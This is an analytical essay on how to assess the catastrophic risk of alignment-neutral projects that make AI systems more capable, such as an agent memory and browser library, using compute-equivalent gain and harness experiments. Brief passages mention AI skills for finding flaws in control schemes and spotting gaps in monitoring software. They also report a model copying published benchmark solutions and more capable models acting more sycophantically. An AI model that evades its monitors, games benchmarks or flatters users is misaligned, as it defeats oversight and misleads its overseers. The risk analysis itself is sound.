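# How to judge the risk of alignment-neutral projects that make AI systems more capable

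## What the question is and how the argument runs

People concerned with catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) tend to sort technical work into two kinds. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and capability research is research whose direct aim is to build stronger AI models. Plenty of work fits neither description. For example, a programmer might write software that lets a model operate a web browser, a company might connect a model to its calendars and invoices, or a university might assemble a dataset of chemistry questions. None of this work trains a stronger model or makes a model more or less inclined to do what people want. But it does let AI systems do more, and the question is whether that can raise the risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe here means an event that kills very many people or leaves humanity permanently unable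 to control its AI systems.

An alignment-neutral project is one whose content neither helps nor hinders alignment and which is not capability research. The nearest idea in the literature is "applications research", Richard Ngo's term in *Defining alignment research* (2024) for machine-learning work that improves performance in fairly narrow domains and is unlikely to generalise far. Ngo thinks most machine-learning research is of this sort. The definition here does not require narrowness, because a browser tool is useful to almost any AI system, and whether a gain stays narrow needs to be tested.

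The label "neutral" is based on a project's content and aim rather than its effects, because effects are hard to foresee, as Ngo points out. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer what it learns. Researchers worked on it as alignment research, and it made language models both more obedient and better at carrying a task through coherently.

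Alignment is a narrower property than it sounds. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, calls an AI aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants. By this definition, from his *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, an assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes its owner wants them is still aligned. An aligned system can also do harm if its operator is malicious. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that a model may obediently help a malicious user with a harmful task. So a project can leave alignment unchanged and still make a system much more dangerous.

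### Capability amplification, in Christiano's sense and in a wider one

Capability amplification here means any addition that lets an existing AI system do more than it could alone, such as tools, memory, data or extra computation. The phrase originally had a more technical meaning, which Christiano (2016) set out in *Capability amplification* for a different purpose.

Christiano uses "policy" to mean a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. To amplify a weak policy A is to build a stronger one, A⁺, typically by using far more computation and calling on A many times. His example is a question-answering system that cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, but can help a person with twenty seconds to spare work it out. The person first asks the easier question of how solubility is measured, then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre of water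 (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

He then asked how far repeated amplification could go. A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ is at least as good as C, or if C is reachable from some policy B that is itself reachable from A. An obstruction divides all policies into a lower set and an upper set such that no amplified policy from the lower set is as good as any policy in the upper set. Ideally, a procedure would start from a policy that does nothing and be able to reach every other policy.

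"Good" covers conduct here as well as skill. Christiano ranks one policy at least as high as another if we would be at least as happy with it in any situation we think might arise, and he hoped that amplification would give a way to define the goals of powerful AI systems. It was an alignment proposal. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that he could see no concrete and consistent setup in which the whole scheme works.)

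The wider use keeps the mechanism but requires only that the system can do more, not that we be happier with the result. The addition may be a few hundred lines of code instead of a vast computation. The two uses overlap in practice. The most general scheme in Christiano's appendix gives the agents a large external memory and lets them run programs against it, which is roughly what ordinary agent software does today.

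Additions of this kind have probably become more powerful. In *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, James Tillman (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can gain from extra computation while it works on a task. In early reasoning models, the gain stopped at about the largest amount of computation the model had used on any one task in training. Some recent models keep improving well past that point, at least in some domains, and Tillman expects better handling of a model's working text to raise the limit further. If he is right, a tool that only helps a model keep track of where it is in a long task is more useful than it was two years ago.

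### An invented project and the argument against it

Suppose a small team writes a free software library that gives AI agents lasting memory and browser access. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal instead of answering once. The library is part of a harness (also called a scaffold), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. It saves an agent's notes and fetches the relevant ones in later sessions, so a job can stretch over days. It also lets the agent open web pages, fill in forms and press buttons. The library works with any model. The team trains no models and neither adds nor removes safety features. They want people to be able to hand over dull office work.

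Under the definitions above, this project is alignment-neutral and a clear case of capability amplification. The argument for worrying about it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The project adds ability to AI systems that already exist.
2. People or AI systems can use added ability to do harm, or the added ability can feed into the development of stronger AI.
3. Because the project is neutral towards alignment, nothing in it offsets these dangers.
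4. Therefore the absence of direct capability research does not show that the project is safe.

The conclusion is only about what counts as evidence of safety. It does not imply that the library is dangerous or that the team should stop.

To test Premise 1, researchers can run the same model on the same tasks with and without the library and compare the results. One measure of the difference is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Scaffolding can significantly improve a model's performance on specific tasks, according to Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), but a particular library may add nothing.

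Premise 2 is also factual, but the word "can" makes it almost too easy to grant. Judging the risk requires knowing how much the project adds to it, compared with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the team had never done the project. For misuse, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable measure called harmful capability uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with one of the most advanced AI models than with the ordinary tools they already have. By the same reasoning, if three rival libraries already offer the invented library's functions for free, a fraudster gains almost nothing from it.

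Premise 3 is the weakest. It is true by definition for alignment, but other things could also offset a danger. The same library might, for example, help a hospital's technicians find and patch holes in their software. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) makes the general point that more intelligent models could more easily avoid failures, but could also more easily act destructively or follow malicious directions. A safer version of premise 3 is that nothing in the project's content guarantees an offset, and the conclusion still follows from that version.

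No measurement can settle how to weigh everyday benefits against a small chance of an enormous loss, or who should carry the burden of proof, because these are value judgements. How bad it would be for stronger AI to arrive a month early is partly a value judgement and partly a factual question about whether alignment work needs serial time, meaning calendar time that extra staff cannot replace. Hobbhahn and Räuker surveyed opinion among people who work on AI safety and found positions ranging from the view that anything that brings advanced AI forward is bad to the view that acceleration is sometimes worth accepting for the sake of other benefits. They could not identify one position as clearly superior.

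### Three ways to cause harm

The most immediate danger is that systems already in use become more dangerous in general, even without any hazardous skill, because the same model can act for longer and in more places. An agent that misreads an instruction would previously have produced one bad paragraph, but with the invented library it might act on its mistake for three days across a hundred websites.

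A project can also improve a particular dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers. One participant in the debate under *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a recent post on the forum LessWrong, worries most about skills that would help an AI seize power but are far from anything AI companies train for. His example is finding flaws in control schemes, the safeguards meant to contain an AI that may be misaligned. Companies already work as hard as they can on general ability, so an outsider adds little to it, but an outsider could account for most of the progress on a skill nobody else is working to improve.

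Finally, the project may bring stronger AI sooner. Developers may use its product in their own research, or it may cause indirect acceleration, which means speeding up AI through side effects such as copied methods, investment, revenue or recruitment. According to a commenter on *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"*, people see the promise of more capable AI and invest, often by founding companies, and the competition that follows leads everyone to seek still more capability.

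A project can improve a model's dangerous skills without bringing stronger AI forward, and the reverse is also possible. A dataset that teaches a model to spot gaps in the software that monitors it sharpens a dangerous skill, but it probably has almost no effect on when the next generation of models arrives. AI developers have told a LessWrong participant that training on one domain typically does not generalise far at smaller scales. Automated negotiation tools could have the opposite effect. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes them as peripheral to core AI progress, yet a successful one could add to the general excitement and attract investment, which would bring stronger AI forward without teaching any model something hazardous. It could also delay stronger AI by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and Vaintrob and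 Cotton-Barratt expect the net effect to be very small. The two risks still need separate tests, because showing that a library is useless for hacking does not show whether AI companies will build on it.

### Side effects and the order of technologies

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for an unintended gain in a model's general capabilities, which include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. A researcher trying to improve a model's score on a safety measure might find one method that only makes the model safer and another that also makes it more capable overall. That extra capability is the externality. Applied beyond safety research, the term means any gain in general AI ability that a project causes without aiming at it. For example, if agents that use the invented library for office work also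 become better at programming, the improvement in programming is an externality.

Their remedy was for safety researchers to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, but this does not work for alignment-neutral projects. A project that contributes nothing to safety has a ratio of zero whether its effect on capabilities is tiny or huge, so an assessor needs to estimate the absolute size of that effect and how much harm it does.

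In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that bans on commercially valuable technologies are very hard to enforce, and that with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. Since people can still influence the speed of development and perhaps its sequence, he recommended differential technological development, which means "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. A later working paper, *Differential technology development*, restates the principle in terms of when technologies arrive relative to one another.

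Bostrom uses "neutral" differently. He calls a development neutral from a security perspective if it advances offence and defence equally. The invented library is neutral towards alignment even if it favours attackers, as it easily could.

Deciding which side a technology belongs on is harder than the principle suggests. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which seems purely defensive but lets the country behind it strike first with less fear of retaliation. He also points out that Bostrom's list of technologies worth promoting included superintelligence, because it would help against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would class it that way. If specialists can disagree so completely about superintelligence, a team is unlikely to be able to classify a browser tool clearly.

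### The case against worrying

Most useful technology helps AI a little, including faster chips, better databases, cheap electricity and a clear statistics textbook that ends up in a training set. A rule against everything that adds to AI ability would forbid most software engineering and a fair amount of ordinary commerce. It would also deprive people of the benefits, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect people to lose more by forgoing useful AI applications as those applications take over more of the world's important work.

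It is also unclear whether restraint would achieve much. Forethought estimates that the applications with the most evident commercial value could be sped up by perhaps a few months or weeks, because the market would have supplied them anyway. Someone might add that the invented library only brings out ability that existing models already have but nobody has yet elicited, known as an overhang, and that the world is better off finding out about it early.

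This argument succeeds against a blanket rule. It doesn't refute the numbered argument, which concluded only that neutrality doesn't prove a project safe, but it does mean that anyone who wants a project stopped or changed has to show that its effect stands out from that of ordinary useful work. A speed-up of a few weeks may still matter. Forethought also holds that, while AI is progressing fast, a small speed-up could change whether a dangerous ability or its remedy arrives first.

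So the dispute comes down to sizes, and an assessment has to find them. It can stop early if a project adds almost nothing. A narrow gain is no reason to stop, since a dangerous skill may itself be narrow. The questions, in order, are these:

1. How much ability does the project add to existing AI systems?
2. Does the gain stay within the intended task, or does it spread to general ability?
3. Is any of the added ability dangerous in itself?
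4. Do the project's methods or products feed back into AI development, and if it publishes only information, does the information?
5. How large is the arrival shift, meaning how much sooner do developers reach a given level of AI ability because of the project, compared with the counterfactual?
6. What does that lost time cost, and what would the project have to give in return?
7. Should the project go ahead, and with what limits?

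## Measuring how much ability a project adds

Testing a model with and without an addition shows what the addition does only if the comparison is fair. The assessor should:

1. keep the model, its settings, the tasks, the grading and the time limit the same on both sides;
2. compare the addition with whatever people would otherwise use, which is rarely a bare model;
3. let both sides spend the same amount on running the model;
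4. repeat the test on several models, weak and strong;
5. include tasks that nobody had in mind when building the addition.

Running cost matters because many additions work by making the model do more. A model that attempts a problem a hundred times and submits its best attempt will usually beat a model that tries once, and the software that organises the attempts may contribute little to the improvement. So the assessor should give the plain system the same budget for longer work or repeated attempts. An assessor worried about misuse should also record the best score at any price, because a criminal who needs only one success may be willing to pay a hundred times the normal cost.

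A project needs to be tested on more than one model, because the same addition can help one model and do nothing for another. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports how well four models followed banking conduct rules under five different harnesses. Averaged over the models, the harnesses' success rates were similar, ranging from 87.3% to 92.1%. But one model scored 93.6% with one harness and 82.1% with another, while for a different model the choice made no detectable difference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that a valid test needs at least two models and two harnesses, run in all four combinations.

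### Compute-equivalent gain

A test of this kind produces a difference in scores, which is hard to interpret. Five extra points in mathematics and five extra points in programming may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit. It is a ratio, C′/C, and the calculation has four steps:

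1. Measure the model's score, p, without the addition. Its training compute is C.
2. Measure the same model's score, p\*, with the addition.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model of the same family would reach p\* without the addition.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations scores 40% on a programming test, and 52% with a new tool. A larger model from the same family, trained with ten times the compute, scores 60% without the tool. Ten times the compute therefore adds 20 points, while the tool adds 12. If scores rise by equal amounts for equal multiples of compute, the tool adds as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(12/20), or about 4. So C′ is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the compute-equivalent gain is about 4.

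If the tool still adds 12 points but the larger model scores only 44%, tenfold compute adds just 4 points. Matching the tool would then take three tenfold increases, for a gain of 1,000. The tool is no better than before, but extra training helps less on this test. A huge figure may therefore reflect a test on which scale barely helps. Davidson and colleagues encountered this problem with Minerva, a mathematics model that combined training on carefully cleaned scientific papers with a vote among its own answers. A straight-line estimate like the one above put its gain on one mathematics benchmark at 1.2 million, a figure they did not believe.

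The method also assumes that the developers split their compute between model size and training data as efficiently as possible. If they split it inefficiently when training the larger model, that model scores lower than it should, and the addition looks better by comparison.

### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues used results from published papers instead of running experiments. They sorted the additions into five kinds: tools, prompting (changing the text the model receives), scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for further training. Most additions had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some above 20. The one-time cost was typically less than 1% of the cost of the original training, but running costs varied enormously.

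| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on factual, mathematics and date questions | about 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT: a web browser | over 13 on a question-answering test | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Memory retrieval: looking up similar stored text | over 43 on one text-prediction dataset, lower on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
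| Chain of thought: asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| LATS: an agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 |
| Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Further training on cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics tests | about 10% | 1 |

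These figures describe models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 era, so they are a poor guide to what a browser adds to a model today. The pattern is still useful, especially the finding that a few people with a small budget could produce gains that would have cost a developer a great deal to achieve through training. Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should leave a safety buffer for additions that nobody has invented yet.

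The survey gives many of the table's figures as "over" some number because published papers rarely test enough models to draw a proper curve. They often show a small model with the addition beating a larger model without it. Toolformer, for example, had 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on factual questions. GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much compute, so the gain must be more than 20 times. The exact figure is unknown because no larger plain model was available for comparison.

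These "lower bounds" are not cautious estimates, though, because the survey generally kept the highest figure when a paper offered several comparisons on a benchmark, and researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does well. Some of the larger models had also had too little training for their size. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from chain of thought with models that probably did not have this defect, it fell from "over 9" to between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks. On an eighth, the calculation failed because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

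A gain of 20 on one benchmark also doesn't make a model as good as one trained with 20 times the compute. More training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, while a calculator improves it at arithmetic. Toolformer had a translation tool but showed no significant improvement at translation, so its gain ranged from 1 (no improvement) to more than 20, depending on the task. Memory retrieval, the closest of these techniques to half of the invented library, made almost no difference on two of the four datasets.

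For agent software, the ratio can be undefined. A bare language model cannot open a web page however much compute its developers use, so no value of C′ exists. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many agent harnesses and suggested comparing one harness with another.

Software can still substitute for a bigger model on tasks that both can attempt. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes harnesses that other AI models wrote for GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose by 0.275, to 0.763 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and all 57 runs beat the same model without a harness. With the best harness, the small model also outperformed a much larger model that had none. As in the 2023 survey, though, the comparison is with a model answering directly, which is the easiest baseline to beat.

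### Three harness experiments from 2026

Several groups have since varied the harness while holding the model and the tasks fixed, which was not possible in the 2023 survey. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published the predictions and the analysis plan before collecting any data. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each attempted 139 questions three times with each of three harnesses. One harness was a simple loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting. Another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third had the model write a complete plan, then gave the plan to a fresh copy of the model to carry out.

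On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right with the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 percentage points. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points. The 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because of a fault on the provider's side, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. The simple loop also had a web browser instead of web search and lacked a text editor, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap came from how the work was organised.

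The structured harnesses outperformed the simple loop without doing more work. On the harder questions, the simple loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, while the harness that planned first averaged 6.4. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with that planning harness was the most accurate combination on these questions (86.0%) and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues collected larger differences from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% of a set of real software bugs with SWE-agent, a harness designed for software work, and 34% with the leaderboard's general-purpose harness. GPT-5 fixed 46% with SWE-agent and 12% with the general-purpose harness, also a difference of 34 percentage points, and the difference for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points. Different teams built these harnesses with different amounts of effort,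 so nobody can tell from the leaderboard which feature caused the differences.

They then ran a controlled experiment with three models, three harnesses and 100 software tasks. Going from the weakest harness to the strongest raised the success rate by 13 points for GLM-5.1 and by 8.5 points each for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6. Swapping the model while keeping the harness changed the result by at most 5 points. However, the weakest harness was deliberately bad. It did not retry after an error, compress long histories or check the model's output.

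In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite result. They ran three models that anyone can download, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, on 642 software tasks with three widely used harnesses. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a command line and little else. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Success rates varied across the harnesses by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3, and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between harnesses 0.3%.

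The harness did change how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) Kimi K3 used per solved task, from 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent to 1.3 million with Pi. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million with all three harnesses. For an alignment-neutral project, halving token use can matter as much as a higher score, because someone with a fixed budget can run twice as many attempts.

### Why the results disagree

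Part of the disagreement is statistical. The 0.3% is a share of the variation between individual passes and failures, most of which comes from luck and from some tasks being harder than others. Averaged over the three models, the success rates were 94.3% with mini-swe-agent, 92.2% with Pi and 95.2% with OpenCode, so 0.3% here corresponds to a spread of three points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the average rose by ten points from the worst harness to the best, which would explain only about 0.7% of the variance on the same measure. The two experiments therefore differ by a factor of about three, much less than it seems when 0.3% is compared with 34 points.

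The two studies' conclusions about whether the model or the harness matters more also depend on which models they tested. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with nearly equal scores, so differences between the models could explain little of the variation in results. Dan and colleagues included one model that was clearly weaker than the other two.

The rest of the disagreement is real, and much of it comes from the choice of baseline. Zhang and colleagues compared a crippled harness with a good one, while Dan and colleagues compared good ones with each other. A good harness can be very small. The core of mini-swe-agent takes about 100 lines of code, and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) puts mini-swe-agent's scores on a standard software benchmark in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the scores are self-reported and come from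 different models and dates. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared its own default harnesses with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. Despite the heavy investment in them, the commercial products did not do measurably better with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

How much a harness adds also depends on the task. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared mini-swe-agent, a plain harness, with OpenCode on ten models and three kinds of software work. Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest Qwen model they tried, scored 2.67 points higher with OpenCode at repairing reported bugs, and 8.80 points higher at writing an entire program from scratch to behave like an existing one. Bug repair follows a fairly fixed routine and usually touches a few files, and AI companies may have trained their models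 on it specifically. Writing a whole program gives the model far more opportunities to go wrong. On one such task, the model probed the original program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests with the plain harness, but needed only 43 probes to pass 68% with a better one.

Finally, a harness can only improve results on tasks the model would otherwise fail. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 already solved about 96% of the tasks in Dan and colleagues' experiment, so a harness could add at most about four percentage points.

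### Do stronger models gain less?

If bigger models eventually do for themselves what a harness does for them now, projects like the invented library will matter less each year, and an assessor could worry less about them. There is a reasonable theoretical case that this will happen. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments that train a model to reproduce, without any harness, what another model achieves with one. When the trained model was large enough, it matched the harnessed model and then overtook it.

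Hu and colleagues found that stronger models gained less from a better harness when repairing bugs. Among the Qwen models, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. They found the reverse for writing whole programs, where only the newest models made consistent use of the more elaborate harness. Starace had predicted that stronger models would gain less, and the prediction failed. On the easier questions, the gap between harnesses did shrink as Anthropic's models got stronger, from 25 points to 13 to 3. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with the strongest model gaining most.

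Some additions make weak models perform worse. *Harness-Zero* (2026) tests a harness in which a second copy of the model reviews each step and can replace it. Compared with a conventional harness written in code, this harness scored 4 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but 12 points lower with the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Qwen's reviewing copy replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, usually with worse ones.

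Comparing harnesses across model sizes can easily produce a false trend. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran five harnesses on small models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. The benefit of a better harness seems to grow with size if the smallest model fails at everything with one of the harnesses being compared, and seems to shrink if the largest model succeeds at everything with both. Wang and Huang concluded that their four sizes could not settle how the benefit changes with size.

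A model probably benefits from an addition when it is good enough to use it but still fails often enough to need it. DeepSeek's models fit this pattern in Hu and colleagues' bug-repair tests. The OpenCode harness did little for the oldest models, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the newest, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. As models improve, a harness stops helping on easier tasks and starts helping on harder ones. An assessor therefore learns little from finding that a library no longer helps on last year's tasks, and should test it on tasks that current models fail about half the time.

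### Measuring the invented library

The library and the figures in this example are invented. The team compares the library with an existing free harness that offers web search and lets an agent keep notes in a plain text file. The tasks are office and research jobs that would take a skilled person between ten minutes and forty hours. The team measures the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon is 9 hours with the free harness and 12 with the library. But the library uses 40% more tokens, and when the team lets the free harness use the same number of tokens, its horizon rises to 10 hours. So the library itself raises the horizon from 10 hours to 12, an increase of 20%.

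To turn this into a compute-equivalent gain, the team needs to know how the horizon grows with training compute. Suppose ten times the compute makes the horizon four times as long in this model's family. Then a horizon 1.2 times as long takes about 1.35 times the compute. That gain is far below most of the 2023 figures, as expected, because those mostly compared an addition with nothing, while the team compared its library with a decent alternative.

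A gain of this size is also hard to detect. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A range of the same relative width around 10 hours would run from less than 5 hours to more than 21, which is far wider than the library's two-hour gain. However, in a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critical post on LessWrong, someone from METR explained that the ranges are wide largely because of uncertainty about the tasks in the test, and that differences between models are generally still significant. Both sides of the team's test use the same tasks, so much of this uncertainty cancels out when the team compares the results directly.

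Luck between runs does not cancel out. If the success rate on tasks of about this length drops by 12 points each time the tasks double in length, lengthening the horizon by 20% raises the success rate by only about 3 points. The team would need roughly 2,000 independent runs on each side to distinguish 50% from 53% with even modest confidence. Using the same tasks on both sides might reduce that number by about a third, if the task explains as much of the variance as it did for Dan and colleagues. A team that tries its library on forty tasks and sees no improvement has not shown that the library is harmless.

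It should also test the memory and the browser separately, because developers are often wrong about which part improves performance. Wang and Huang built their own harness around six checks that run before the agent may declare a job finished. Switching off all six made no clear difference to the score at any model size, but removing one rule that stops the agent from repeating itself lowered the smallest model's score by 0.411 on a scale from 0 to 1. Memory needs particular scrutiny. When Hu and colleagues added software that compresses an agent's history, it cut the text the models had to read by more than half but lowered their scores by about 4 to 5 points, because it removed details they needed later. The library fetches only the notes it rates as relevant, so it could fail in the same way.

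Apart from a weak baseline and unequal budgets, these errors would make the library look more powerful than it is:

- The browser finds the answers online. While Dan and colleagues were repairing their benchmark, a leading model copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With the site that hosts them blocked, only 237 of those successes held up.
- The grader counts a run as a success because it ended without an error. In Wang and Huang's experiment 127 of 357 runs left none of the files the task asked for, and 85 of those 127 ended normally.
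- The team improves the library on the same tasks that it later uses for the test, or tries many sets of tasks and reports the best one.

Others would hide a real gain:

- Every task fits into a single session, so lasting memory never comes into play.
- There are too few long tasks. The same reply from METR conceded this about its own test suite, and said that Claude Opus 4.6 had already gone beyond what the suite could measure accurately.
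- Crashes that have nothing to do with the library count as failures, as they did in the version of Starace's result that halved the gap for Opus.
- The team tests the library on the day it is finished. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its original time-horizon study, and a library's users will have much longer than that to learn what works.

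## Testing whether the added ability stays narrow

A project that makes a model better at dating old coins, and at nothing else, adds almost no risk of catastrophe. AI developers can't use the skill to build stronger models, and criminals can't do much with it. Most added abilities are less narrow. If the project trains a model, the model may carry what it learned over to other tasks. If it produces a tool, users may apply the tool to jobs its makers never considered. Other developers may also copy the method and use it to improve a different skill.

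### The X-Risk Sheet as a first filter

Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide includes a questionnaire called an X-Risk Sheet, which researchers fill in about their own safety papers. Its questions on general tasks and general goals suit an alignment-neutral project just as well. In effect, the assessor considers whether the work improves performance on the problems that capability researchers usually study, and whether it serves an aim that would help with almost anything, such as better reasoning or decision-making.

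*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes training the language model Qwen 3.6-27B to rate critiques of arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy. The task is mostly narrow, since few capability researchers compete to rate critiques in decision theory, but the team's goal is more general. They hope to build a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training to help it improve. A good reward model for questions without checkable answers could be useful far outside philosophy.

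For the invented library, the answer to both questions is yes, because remembering things and using a browser help with most office jobs and a good deal of research. The answers would be the same if the library helped a hundred times as much or barely helped, so they don't show how large the effect is. The people who give them also have an interest in the result. A well-explained "no" to both questions is therefore a reason to move on, but if either answer is "yes", there is reason to measure how much the project helps with other work.

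Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much a method improves performance on its intended goal and how much it improves a proxy for general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike anything the model trained on. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without making the model much more accurate. A skill that tends to rise with general ability can therefore still be improved separately.

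### A general-ability score from many models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, offer a way to estimate how closely a skill follows general ability. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, which would let a company present a bigger model as progress on safety. Their calculation works for any skill:

1. Collect the scores of *m* models on *b* ordinary capability benchmarks in a table B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
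2. Rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.
3. Find the first principal component, PC₁. This is a set of weights, one per benchmark, whose squares add up to 1. Of all such sets, it is the one for which the weighted sum of scores varies most from model to model.
4. Give each model *i* the capability score (B · PC₁)ᵢ, which is its own weighted sum.
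5. Rank the models by capability score and again by the target skill, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

When no models tie, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models are in the same order on both lists, except that the second and third swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

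Ren and colleagues used twelve benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and tests of common sense. They analysed 26 chat models, and separately 27 base models (models without the further training that turns them into assistants). Among the chat models, PC₁ accounted for 70.8% of the variance in scores, so a single number could summarise most of the differences in their scores. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 on PC₁, while the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

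To judge what counts as a high correlation, they noted that the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. They called anything below 40% low. These were some of the results for chat models, with every score arranged so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
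|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | answering when the context settles the matter | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
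| CrowS-Pairs | absence of stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | not filling gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | ethical conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A benchmark's name or purpose is a poor guide to how closely its scores correlate with general ability. The two halves of BBQ were both written for research on bias, yet their correlations with general ability differ by more than 110 points. Scores on tests of ethical knowledge closely follow general ability, while scores for ethical behavior in a game do not. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of general ability, and concluded that researchers should measure the correlation instead of arguing about it.

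The paper counted negative figures as low, which makes sense for its purpose because a company can't improve those scores just by building a bigger model. For testing narrowness, however, −66.8% is a strong link, and it means that the more capable models in the sample tended to give in to users more. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

Twenty-six models is also a small sample. If they were all independent, a true correlation anywhere between about −10% and 65% could plausibly produce the measured 33.2% for Discrim-Eval. Many are related models from the same companies, so the real uncertainty is larger. An assessor should probably treat a result near the 40% line as inconclusive.

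### From a correlation to a single project

A high correlation of this kind doesn't show that a particular addition has broad effects. The correlation is measured across existing models, which differ mainly in size and amount of training, and increasing either improves nearly every skill. A project instead changes one model in a particular way. Toolformer's tools, for example, improved its arithmetic but not its translation, although both skills almost certainly rise with general ability.

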